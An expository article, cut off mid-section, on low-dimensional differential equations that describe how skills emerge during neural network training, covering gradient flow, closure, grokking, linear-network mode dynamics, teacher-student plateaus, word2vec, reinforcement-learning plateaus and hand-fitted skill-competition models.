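# Low-dimensional equations for how behaviors emerge during neural network training

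## Training as a system that changes over time

Low-dimensional equations for neural network training are differential equations in a few variables, meant to reproduce, and sometimes predict, how a network's behavior changes as it learns. A network may have billions of parameters, but the curves researchers plot during training are often simple, such as a smooth decline, an S-shape, or a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. Equations with one or two variables produce the same shapes in many areas of physics and biology. It is an open question whether training has more in common with those systems than the shapes of the curves.

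A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. An image or a sentence goes in and a prediction comes out. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the predictions are on the training data, and gradient descent lowers it by a simple rule. At each step the training program works out how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, then moves every weight a small distance the opposite way:

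w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, so the weights follow a noisy path. A random number called the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing the seed gives a different run of the same training setup. During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and measure them. Each quantity they measure is called an observable, such as the loss, the accuracy on some skill, the strength of an internal feature, or the rate of a behavior.

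In *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, Dogra and Redman (2020) write training as w(t+1) = T(w(t)), where w(t) is the network's weights at step t and T is the training algorithm. For simplicity, they assume that T stays the same throughout the run. This makes the system autonomous, meaning that its next state depends only on its current state and not on the time step. Common training methods complicate this assumption because many lower the learning rate on a schedule, and popular optimizers keep running averages of past gradients. Both can be included in the state, but that requires more variables.

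Astronomers had to infer the laws of motion from observation, but the rules that govern a neural network's training are written in its code. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this advantage, noting that training exposes its own "equations of motion" and that anyone can record every weight and gradient. The paper argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the known ingredients interact nonlinearly and in an enormous number of dimensions. It therefore proposes aiming for coarse statistics and for numerical predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

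### From steps to a smooth flow

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate of change of some quantities from their current values, so a starting point determines how they evolve from then on. Gradient descent approaches an ODE called gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w), as its steps shrink toward zero and their number grows. Here w is the network's weights and L is the loss. Gradient flow is appealing because it can be analyzed with calculus. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats it as an idealization of small-step gradient descent rather than as a different way of learning.

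Gradient flow is known to stop approximating gradient descent well when the curvature of the loss is too high for the learning rate. Take the one-weight loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ηS), where η is the learning rate. If S is below 2/η, x shrinks toward zero. If S is above 2/η, x flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step, which never happens under gradient flow. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network with a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit on curvature was 200. The largest curvature climbed to this limit at around step 2,900, and the weights began to oscillate and the loss rose. The oscillation then pushed the curvature back down, and training continued near the limit, with the weights still oscillating, on a path that gradient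 flow does not follow.

The "central flow" is an ODE for the time-averaged path of training. It predicts long runs of several practical architectures with high numerical accuracy. It applies only when every training step uses the full dataset rather than a random batch. The flow is smooth, but its equation still has as many variables as the network has weights.

### Closure

A network's full weights determine their own next step in training, but a few observables may not. Two networks can match on every measured observable and later develop differently because they differ in something that wasn't measured. Every low-dimensional equation for training therefore assumes closure, which means that the chosen observables predict their own future values closely enough without information about the rest of the network.

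Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, give about the smallest example in which it fails. Their network has two weights, a and w, and its output is the product u = aw. The desired output is 2 and the loss is ½(u − 2)². Under gradient flow the output obeys

du/dt = −(a² + w²)(u − 2)

One copy starts at a = 1, w = 1 and another at a = 2, w = ½. Both output 1, but the first copy's output rises at speed 2 and the second's at speed 4.25, so no equation in u alone can describe both.

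One repair is to track K = a² + w² as well. The pair (u, K) does close, with dK/dt = −4u(u − 2), but this spends two variables on describing two weights and saves nothing. A better repair comes from Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, who use the fact that gradient flow never changes the difference c = a² − w² in a network of this kind. With c constant, K equals √(c² + 4u²), and

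du/dt = −√(c² + 4u²) (u − 2)

That is a single ODE in one variable. For the two starting points above, c is 0 and 3.75, and the formula gives speeds of 2 and 4.25. Because c depends on the starting weights, runs with different seeds follow different one-variable equations, and a curve averaged over ten seeds may not follow any of them.

In larger networks, the number of variables needed depends on how many of the network's outputs the equation must reproduce. Wang and colleagues also trained a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 weights on three inputs, and derived an ODE for 15 averages of products of weights. It reproduced the network's outputs to within about 10⁻¹³. The neurons were ReLUs, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, and the equation holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs. The test covered a short stretch of training in which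 none did. The 15 numbers determine the outputs only at those three inputs. For a broad class of such networks, recovering the output at every possible input takes at least two numbers per hidden neuron, or 480 at this width.

Exact closure is rare. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) proves that, in networks that multiply two wide weight matrices, closure fails with probability one if the starting weights are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. The two-weight product, with its conserved difference, belongs to the only exception. The standard is strict because a single rule has to work for every possible loss function. Someone who studies one loss and can tolerate a small error needs much less, and the theorem doesn't rule out approximate closure.

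In certain two-layer networks that learn from a stream of fresh examples, performance depends only on a few overlaps between weight vectors. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) replaces the full weights with these overlaps without approximation, though the resulting equations are still random. As the number of input dimensions grows, the randomness averages out, leaving a closed system of ODEs, which *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) takes closure of the chosen statistics as its key assumption. Outside such settings, closure is uncertain and can only be checked by measurement.

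### Grokking, onset and the choice of ruler

The best-known sudden change in training is grokking, in which a network begins to perform well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. In their most dramatic example, division modulo 97, the network was trained on half of the table. It got those entries almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to get the hidden half right, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports weaker grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. Zhao doubts that one cause explains every case.

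To time such a change, researchers pick a level and record the onset, the training step at which the observable first passes it. Power and colleagues used 99% accuracy on the hidden entries and took the median over seven seeds. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percent of the data increased the median time to onset by 40 to 50%. Zhao warns that raising the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay.

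Accuracy can also make smooth improvement look sudden, because it counts only whether the network's most probable answer is right. Suppose the probability a network gives to the right answer climbs smoothly from 1% to 45% on every test question, but some wrong answer stays slightly more probable. Accuracy remains at zero, then jumps once the right answer becomes the most probable.

Researchers look for an order parameter, a term from physics for a measurable quantity whose value indicates which phase a system is in. It might be near 0 while a network memorizes and near 1 once it applies a rule. Zhao finds an order parameter most convincing when it differs from the metric it is meant to explain. For addition modulo a prime, a good candidate is how closely the network's internal features match the periodic waves that solve the task, because this match can improve well before test accuracy does.

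### Two ways to get a sudden rise

If even a well-chosen, continuous observable stays flat and then rises sharply, the equation behind it may or may not contain a real change of regime.

The change of regime is a bifurcation: a shift in which states a system can settle into. The two-weight network has one if it starts with a = w and its training includes weight decay, a standard technique that constantly pulls every weight toward zero. With a pull of strength d, the output obeys

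du/dt = 2u(2 − d − u)

When d is below 2, any positive output, however small, grows and settles at 2 − d. When d is above 2, the output shrinks back to zero, and further training doesn't help. At d = 2, the stable state switches between zero and 2 − d. Someone who slowly lowered d during a run would see no change for a long time and then see learning begin. In this bifurcation, the new stable state emerges gradually from the old one. In more abrupt bifurcations, the state the system occupies disappears and the system jumps to a distant one.

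Now switch the weight decay off. With d = 0 and x = u/2, the same equation becomes dx/dt = 4x(1 − x), a case of the logistic equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − x)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve. The stable state is x = 1 from the first step to the last, and nothing bifurcates. The curve can look every bit as abrupt. Set r = 0.01 per step and compare a small start with a tiny one:

| Starting value of x | Steps to reach 1% | Steps to reach 50% | Steps to reach 99% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
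|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 462 | 921 | 1,381 | 439 |
| 0.00000001 | 1,383 | 1,842 | 2,302 | 439 |

The time to reach one half is ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)/r, where x₀ is the starting value, so every tenfold cut in x₀ adds about 230 steps. The time from 10% to 90% is 2 ln 9/r, which does not depend on x₀. A long wait followed by a fast rise therefore does not require a phase transition. While x is small, it grows by about 1% of itself per step, whether it is at 0.00000001 or 0.001, but on an ordinary plot all of this growth looks flat. An experimenter whose instrument cannot detect values below 1% would see no change for the first three quarters of the wait. Plotting ln(x/(1 − x)) against time instead gives a straight line.

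The shape of a single curve may not show which kind of suddenness produced it, but perturbing the system will. Multiplying x by ten early in a logistic run makes the rise come about 230 steps sooner. After the same change in the two-weight network with d above 2, the output sinks back to zero.

### Fit, forecast and intervention

Researchers can put an equation for training through three tests of very different difficulty. The easiest is to fit a run they have already seen. A good fit is weak evidence for the equation, because a logistic curve with a free start, rate and ceiling will follow most S-shaped data. A harder test is to forecast a new run, or a later stage of the same one, with the constants fixed in advance. The hardest is to predict how an intervention, such as changing the weight decay, the data or some internal feature, will affect the curve.

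In the two-weight network, an equation can fit one run perfectly but fail to forecast another run or the effect of an intervention. The equation du/dt = 2u(2 − u) exactly fits the run that starts at a = w = 1. It fails to forecast the run from a = 2, w = ½, where learning starts more than twice as fast as the equation predicts. Doubling a and halving w at the starting point of the first run leaves the output unchanged, so an equation in u alone implies that nothing has changed, but the learning speed rises from 2 to 4.25. Zhao includes this kind of intervention test in a procedure for studying abrupt learning, which consists of tracking the hidden variables, writing a reduced model for them, and testing the model by intervening.

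How an equation is obtained affects how it is likely to fail. Some researchers derive theirs from the learning rule, as Wang and colleagues did with their 15 averages. Such an equation is only as good as its assumptions, and it stops holding when a neuron switches. Others propose an equation by hand, based on an analogy or a hunch about the mechanism, and fit its constants to the curves. The risk is that a flexible formula can fit well without describing the mechanism. Others use an algorithm to find the equation from measured curves. Sparse regression, for instance, keeps a few terms from a long list of candidates. However, several different equations may reproduce the same curves equally well. Derived equations still need to be tested. Cohen and colleagues derived their central flows by informal reasoning, and the case for them depends on how well they predict real runs.

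## Equations derived from gradient descent in solvable networks

For a few kinds of network, a low-dimensional equation can be derived from gradient descent under certain assumptions about the network, the data and the starting weights. The simplest case builds on the two-weight network above, whose output u follows du/dt = 2u(2 − u) when its weights start equal. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that training a much wider network can amount to training many such two-weight networks side by side, one for each pattern in the data.

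### One equation per pattern

The network has to be linear, meaning that it multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. With one hidden layer, it computes y = W₂W₁x, which a single matrix could also compute. Training is still nonlinear because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix.

Suppose the inputs are plants and animals and the outputs are their features, such as having roots or being able to move. A matrix C records how strongly each input goes with each output. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, splits C into separate patterns:

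C = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each q is a contrast among the inputs, such as plants versus animals. Each p is the matching contrast among the outputs, such as roots versus movement. The strength of the pattern is s, which is large when many examples share the contrast.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. C then holds everything about the data that affects training. They also assume that the starting weights are aligned with the data, so that each pattern passes through its own direction in the hidden layer and never mixes with the others. Two numbers then describe the network's grasp of a pattern: a, the weight from the input contrast into the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output contrast. Under gradient flow on the squared error,

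τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The product u = ab is the learned strength of the pattern, and it obeys τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). The last assumption is that the weights start small and balanced, with a = b. Then a² + b² equals 2u, and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is a logistic equation with ceiling s. A pattern that starts at u₀ is half learned after (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀) steps. Take τ = 1,000 steps and start every pattern at u = 0.001:

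| Strength s of the pattern | Step at which it is 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 968 | 1,334 | 1,701 |
| 1 | 2,355 | 3,453 | 4,552 |
| 0.3 | 5,839 | 9,501 | 13,163 |

The network has learned 90% of the strongest pattern before it has learned 10% of the next. If the data held only the two stronger patterns, the squared error would start near 10, fall to about 1 by step 1,700, and flatten out before falling again. Both drops would happen without any change in the learning rule, the data or the learning rate.

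The stages come from depth. For a linear network with L weight matrices, all starting with equal strength, Saxe and colleagues derive

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With a single matrix, the factor in u disappears. Every pattern is half learned after about 693 steps, whatever its strength, and there is no plateau. With three matrices and the same starting strength of 0.001, the pattern with s = 1 takes about 9,145 steps to reach one half, compared with 3,453 for two matrices, though its climb from 10% to 90% is slightly faster. Extra layers mostly lengthen the plateau, because they multiply more small numbers together early in training.

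Retuning the learning rate for each depth makes the delay much less severe. The theory then predicts that a very deep linear network needs only a finite number of steps more than a shallow one. Saxe and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using networks of 3 to 100 layers that started from aligned weights, and they tried twenty learning rates at each depth. As predicted, learning time leveled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate was inversely proportional to depth.

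### Starting from random weights

Real networks start from random weights, not weights computed from the patterns in their data. Several patterns then share each hidden direction, and the equations contain extra terms in which the patterns compete. This competition pushes them apart until each has its own direction. Saxe and colleagues could not solve this case exactly, so they simulated it, using 32 items whose 1,000 features followed a branching tree of categories. The sigmoid curves reasonably approximated both a linear network with small random weights and a network with tanh neurons, which respond almost linearly to weak signals and saturate for strong ones. Both kinds of network tended to reach the halfway mark later than the formula predicts.

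This is better evidence than a good fit to an S-shaped curve, because the strengths s come from the data before training begins and τ comes from the learning rate, which leaves little to adjust afterwards. For the tanh result, however, the paper warns that such agreement is "likely to be problem dependent".

The balance assumption is easier to defend. As in the two-weight network, a² − b² never changes during training, so if the weights start small, their squares can differ only by a small constant. Once u has grown well past that constant, the imbalance hardly matters. But it can still change how long the wait before onset lasts, which makes the onset harder to forecast.

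### Students, teachers and plateaus

In the 1990s, physicists derived the overlap equations mentioned earlier, which allow nonlinear neurons. Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each training step uses a new random input, which the teacher labels. In the version later work has examined most, each network has one hidden layer and sums the outputs of its hidden neurons.

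The student has weight vectors J₁, J₂, … and the teacher has B₁, B₂, …. Saad and Solla track the overlaps Q = Jᵢ·Jₖ between student vectors and R = Jᵢ·Bₙ between student and teacher vectors. The overlaps between teacher vectors, T = Bₙ·Bₘ, describe the task and stay fixed. If each network has two hidden neurons and the input has 1,000 dimensions, seven equations, for three different Qs and four Rs, replace the student's 2,000 weights.

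The equations close because each hidden neuron responds only to a weighted sum of the input's components. If the components are independent random numbers, these sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which the overlaps Q, R and T specify completely. The average error and the average change in the overlaps at each training step are therefore functions of the overlaps alone. A single step changes the overlaps by order 1/N, where N is the input dimension, so a visible change takes roughly N steps, and the randomness of individual examples averages out over that many steps. Saad and Solla state in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* that the method becomes exact as N grows. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) later proved this for this kind of network.

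The solutions show a long plateau in the error. Early in training, all the student's neurons become similar, and each overlaps about equally with every neuron of the teacher. The error stops falling because nothing yet pushes a student neuron toward one teacher neuron over another. This state is unstable, so tiny differences left over from the random start grow until the neurons specialize and the error drops. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), a student with four neurons learned from a teacher with two, and after the plateau two student neurons matched each teacher neuron. The paper relates the length of the plateau to the logarithm of the variance in the starting overlaps. The timing of a logistic curve's rise also depends logarithmically on its starting value.

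The specialized state is stable throughout training, so leaving such a plateau is not a bifurcation. The same symmetry can produce a true phase transition when the amount of data is varied instead of the training time. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl and Schlösser analyzed students trained to equilibrium on a fixed set of examples. With two hidden neurons, specialization sets in continuously once the training set passes a critical size, whereas with three or more it appears abruptly.

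The derivation assumes that each training step uses a fresh example. *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* (Coolen and Saad, 2000) examines training sets whose size is proportional to the input dimension, so examples repeat during training. The student's weights become correlated with those examples, the weighted sums of the inputs are no longer Gaussian, and the few overlaps no longer suffice to describe the dynamics. Grokking experiments are an extreme case of such repetition, so the classical overlap equations don't carry over to them.

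### Word vectors learned from Wikipedia

The mode equation also appears in word2vec, a practical language algorithm that gives every word a vector and adjusts the vectors so that words that appear near each other in text point in similar directions. The vectors can complete analogies by arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

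Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified word2vec in two main ways. They replaced its loss function with a polynomial approximation that is accurate for short vectors, and they chose weightings that make every pair of words count equally. They also gave each word one vector where word2vec uses two. Training then becomes the task of matching the products of word vectors to a table M, whose entry for words i and j is

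M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The entries run from −2, for words that never meet, to nearly 2, for words that meet far more often than chance predicts. Like the matrix C in the linear network, M breaks up into patterns with strengths λ. If the word vectors start out aligned with the strongest patterns, the variance x of the vectors along each pattern follows

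dx/dt = x(λ − x)

in suitable units of time. Apart from a factor of 2, this is the equation of Saxe and colleagues. No one supplied labels, and the derivation assumes nothing about the statistics of the text.

Karkada and colleagues go further than the 2013 paper in analyzing random starting weights. In the limit where these weights approach zero, the vectors align with the patterns of M while they are still too short to affect the loss much, and then follow the aligned solution. Karkada and colleagues drop terms that become negligible in this limit and leave a fully rigorous proof to future work.

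The experiment used two billion tokens of English Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 dimensions. Training used small batches, a finite learning rate and fairly large starting weights, though the derivation's assumptions exclude all three. The strengths still rose one after another and closely matched the predicted curves. The first three patterns were recognizable topics: personal names, government and geography. The simplified model answered 65.1% of a standard set of analogies correctly, compared with 68.0% for word2vec itself. Computing the patterns of M directly, without training, gave 66.3%. In real word2vec, the patterns mix slightly as they grow, so it matches the theory less closely.

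The equations are easy to solve mostly because all word pairs have equal weight. With arbitrary weights, the task becomes a matrix problem that is NP-hard in general, and Karkada and colleagues can no longer say which patterns the model learns or when. They note that word2vec's recommended settings happen to give word pairs roughly equal weight.

A skill such as completing analogies depends on many of these patterns at once. The direction from "went" to "going", for instance, draws on a handful of strong patterns, several of them related to history and change over time, plus many weak ones that act as noise. As training adds patterns, the direction first becomes clearer and later becomes noisier. In *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Karkada and colleagues measured accuracy on separate families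 of analogies and found that accuracy on each family rose abruptly from zero at its own critical model size. They estimated this size from the theory, and simulations showed the estimate to be reliable. A model holds more patterns if it is larger or further along in training, so the theory is also relevant to when a skill appears during a run.

### Learning from a rare reward

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards that depend on the results of its actions, without being shown the right answers. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted the teacher-student method to this setting in *The RL Perceptron*. Their student is a single weight vector w with D components. In each episode, it receives T random inputs and makes a two-way choice on each. A hidden teacher vector defines the correct choices. In the simplest version, the student receives a reward at the end of the episode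 only if all T choices were correct, and its weights stay the same after an episode without a reward.

Two overlaps describe the student completely as D grows: R, its overlap with the teacher, and Q, its squared length. Let ρ = R/√Q measure how well the two vectors line up. The chance of one correct choice is P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, and

dR/dα = (η/√(2π)) (1 + ρ) P^(T−1)

dQ/dα = η √(2Q/π) (1 + ρ) P^(T−1) + (η²/T) P^T

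where α is the number of episodes divided by D, and η combines the learning rate with the size of the reward.

The factor P^(T−1) delays learning. An untrained student makes the right choice half the time, so with T = 12 it earns a reward in about one episode out of 4,096. Each additional choice halves the initial growth rate of R. As the student improves, P rises and rewards become more common, so learning speeds up. The expected reward therefore stays flat and then rises sharply, and the plateau lengthens with T. An ordinary supervised perceptron, which learns from the correct answer to every input, has no such plateau.

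Simulated students with D = 900 closely followed the two equations. Patel and colleagues derived the equations with the informal methods of statistical physics, though they expect the techniques behind the 2019 proof would make the derivation rigorous. Their update rule simplifies REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, but simulations with the exact algorithm gave curves of the same general shape.

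The equations also describe how changing the reward affects learning. A penalty for failed episodes shortens the plateau, because the student also learns from failure. If the penalty is too large, a second stable state appears in which the student performs poorly, and most random initializations lead to it. The appearance of this state is a bifurcation, as described in the previous section, and learning slows sharply when the penalty is just below the size that causes it. Rewarding the student for getting most choices right also speeds up early learning, but it lowers final accuracy, because some wrong choices now earn a reward.

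Patel and colleagues looked for this last trade-off in two video games. In a modified version of Bossfight, players had to dodge projectiles for 100 time steps, and a one-layer network received 6,720 numbers per frame. Networks that trained with four lives improved faster at first, but those with one life overtook them. In Pong, a deeper network learned more slowly when it had to survive longer to earn a reward, but the researchers ran out of computing time before final accuracy was clear. Neither game tests the equations numerically, because the solvable model assumes that the student's choices don't affect its next inputs, and in a game they affect almost all of them.

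### A small transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, violate most of the linear theory's assumptions. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland tested how much of the theory still holds in a very small transformer. It had one layer and one attention head, the component that lets a model use earlier words when it predicts the next. The transformer learned 92 three-word sentences such as "robin can fly", built from eight plants and animals, four relations and 36 possible endings.

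Training went through two phases. The network first learned which endings go with each relation, for example that "can" precedes "grow" more often than "sing". This information passes through only two weight matrices. The network then learned, more slowly, to take the plant or animal into account, which requires a path through four. The equation for deeper linear networks suggests that learning should take longer on the longer path, but the patterns learned in the second phase were also weaker, which could also have slowed learning.

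Jones and McClelland then split the training data into patterns, as in the linear theory, and tracked the strength of each one in the transformer's predictions. Leaving aside the first pattern, which captures the overall frequency of endings, stronger patterns rose earlier, climbed more steeply and leveled off higher. The mode equation predicts these qualitative features, and they appeared here despite a different loss function and several nonlinear operations. This agreement is weaker than a numerical fit, and the order of events is easier to predict than their timing.

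One curve in the experiment shows why the choice of observable matters. The probability that the network gave to "leaves" after "pine has" rose and later fell, because the network learned what plants have in common before it learned what separates a pine from an oak. Describing this curve with autonomous equations takes at least two variables, because the solutions of a one-variable equation can't change direction. Someone who tracked only this behavior might wrongly conclude that the network had learned something and then forgotten it, even though each underlying pattern only grew.

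The attention head gave equal weight to the two words throughout training, and the matrices that control where attention goes barely changed. Each sentence contained only one plant or animal, so the task required little selective attention.

### The trouble with linearity

Linearity is the first important assumption to fail in realistic networks. Whitened inputs, squared error and carefully chosen starting weights are also rare in practice, but theorists have partly relaxed these assumptions. The word2vec solution requires no assumptions about the data, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends exact solutions for linear networks to starting weights that range from "lazy", where training hardly changes the network's internal features, to "rich", where it changes them a great deal. *How are linear representations learned* (2026) seeks exact solutions for how networks form abstract representations.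 Nonlinearity is a bigger problem because it undermines the idea of fixed patterns. A linear network's patterns can be listed before training starts, but in a nonlinear network the hidden layer's response to an input depends on which neurons are active, and training changes that.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that the exact solution requires a squared-error loss, while language models normally train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the word that actually came next. In the paper's experiment, a simplified model of next-word prediction trained with a reweighted squared error learned all its patterns at the same time rather than in stages. Whether a model learns in stages therefore depends on both the data and the loss, so stages seen in one setup may not appear in another.

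Nonlinear networks often behave almost linearly at the start of training. Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions for linear networks to describe the early training of a tanh network with small weights well, but not to stay accurate once the neurons begin to saturate. This gives little reason to expect the solutions to describe a skill that appears late in training.

Other theorists build nonlinear networks out of linear pieces. ReLU neurons only pass or block signals, so the active part of a ReLU network is linear for any one input. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses this to extend the linear theory to ReLU networks through "gated" networks, in which switches control which linear modules handle which inputs. Each module can then have its own exact equations, but the theorist has to find the right arrangement of switches before writing those equations. In a large network trained on ordinary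 data, finding that arrangement may be as hard as the original problem.

Karkada and colleagues take a more pragmatic view and suggest looking for similar approximations in more complex systems. Their simplifications are not strictly true of word2vec, but they are close enough for the solution to work. Attention will be a hard test of this approach. In "The robin in the tree has wings", a transformer has to learn that "has wings" belongs to the robin, even though the tree is nearer. Learning this requires the matrices that hardly changed in Jones and McClelland's experiment, and their linear analysis does not cover how those matrices change during training.

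## Equations proposed by hand and fitted to small networks

When a network is too complicated to derive equations for, a researcher can guess them from a pattern in its training curves or from the known equations of a simpler network. A useful measure of such a guess is how many curves it reproduces per fitted constant, especially in runs not used for fitting.

### Skills learned one after another

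Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, started from a pattern they call the Domino effect. They trained a small network on two unrelated sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. In each task, the network receives a string of bits and must determine whether the number of 1s in a few particular positions is odd or even. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although it contributes a tenth as much to the gradient and so might be expected to take ten times as long. Performance on the rarer task began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common one.

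The likely cause is Adam, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) in this experiment. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Sign gradient descent is the extreme version, in which every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. As long as the common task has the larger gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare task makes almost no progress. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient vanishes and the rare task determines the signs instead. Liu and colleagues checked this in a toy model in which each skill is a direction in the space of weights. With plain gradient descent, the rare task's learning time grew in inverse proportion to its frequency. With sign gradient descent, it leveled off at twice the common task's learning time, and with Adam it fell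 in between.

They then wrote down a simpler equation, the Resource model, in which tasks compete for a limited capacity to change the weights. Let uᵢ be the fraction of task i that the network has yet to learn, which starts at 1, and let pᵢ be the task's frequency. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

Here η is an overall speed that depends on the learning rate and the number of weights. Each task's share of the capacity is the size of its gradient, pᵢuᵢ, divided by the total. N₀ stands for capacity lost to noise and is the only constant to fit.

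The equation explains why total learning time grows linearly with the number of tasks. If N₀ is zero and the equations for all the tasks are added up, the numerators sum to the denominator, so the total left to learn, u₁ + u₂ + …, falls at the constant speed η. With n tasks this total starts at n, so learning everything takes time n/η, whatever the task frequencies. A rare task makes little progress until the others are mostly learned, but then its own u falls at nearly the full speed η. A positive N₀ adds a delay proportional to N₀.

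The Domino model is the special case in which N₀ is zero and each task is far more frequent than the next. At the start, p₁u₁ makes up nearly the whole denominator, so u₁ falls linearly at rate η while the other tasks make almost no progress. The first task finishes at time 1/η, the second starts then and finishes at 2/η, and so on. When the frequencies are closer together, the tasks overlap. In the Resource model without waste, if one task is ten times as frequent as another, the rare task is 21% learned when the common one reaches 90%, and it takes 1.7 times as long as the common one to reach 90%.

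Liu and colleagues could match the Resource model to their toy model for 10 or 100 tasks at once by tuning N₀. The same N₀ worked when they changed the number of tasks or their frequencies, but they needed a new one when they changed the learning rate, the noise or the batch size. One constant therefore fits many curves, but these curves come from another simplified model rather than a neural network.

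The equations match real networks less well. In one experiment, a network learned three parity tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. Performance on the third task began to improve right after the first two reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four other bits, the network learned the new task much later, which suggests that it had been using the first two answers to compute the third.

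Liu and colleagues described this dependence by multiplying the third task's speed by (s₁s₂)^γ, where s₁ and s₂ are the learned fractions of the first two tasks. They report decent agreement with the experiment, but this is hard to reconcile with the value they give for γ, 0.01. A long delay needs a large exponent, and at 0.01 the factor already exceeds 0.9 when each of the first two tasks is only 1% learned, so it would hardly delay the third.

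For the version with four unrelated bits, a single frequency of 0.0045 for the third task matched only the first 2,000 steps. The researchers then raised it to 0.08 by hand, so fitting this one curve took two values and a switching time. It is fairly clear that the single frequency failed because the Resource model lacks the self-reinforcing growth that gives a logistic curve its slow start. The gradient for a parity task is tiny at a random starting point and grows as the network approaches a solution, whereas a task on its own in the Resource model learns fastest at the very beginning.

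The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an intervention. If tasks delay each other by competing for the same weights, separating the weights should remove the delay. Liu and colleagues trained a network to square two numbers, x and y, where y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs with different seeds, y took at least twice as long to learn as x. They then split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, and in most runs y took about as long to learn as x. The test requires no fitted constant, but it measures the ratio of two learning times, not the shape of a curve.

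In a larger experiment, the researchers trained networks on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. If the frequency of task i is proportional to 1/i², the Domino model predicts that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If the network instead learns every task separately, at a speed proportional to its frequency, the loss falls only as 1/√t. Across a range of power laws, the loss under the best-performing versions of Adam tended to fall at a rate between the two predictions.

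Because rare skills are learned late, Liu and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to words that a small language model, GPT-2, predicted badly. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps sped up learning the most. Continuing for longer reduced the benefit and could slow training, perhaps because some words are unpredictable noise. These results support the general picture but do not test the equation, which needs a list of skills and their frequencies. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, and the paper gives no method for making one.

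### Five curves from one constant

Assuming instead that a network learns its tasks independently leads to a different equation. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) tested it on multitask sparse parity, where the tasks and their frequencies are known exactly. Each input has five control bits that indicate the task, followed by 32 random bits. For each task, the network must output 5 or −5 depending on the parity of three particular bits. The frequency of task k is proportional to k^(−1.6), so the first task makes up 59% of the data and the fifth 4.5%.

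The observable is the skill strength Rₖ, which measures how well the network's outputs on task k line up with the correct answers. It is near zero in an untrained network and reaches S = 5 in a perfect one. The model of Nam and colleagues has the correct answers built in, as functions gₖ, and learns only how strongly to use each one:

f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + …

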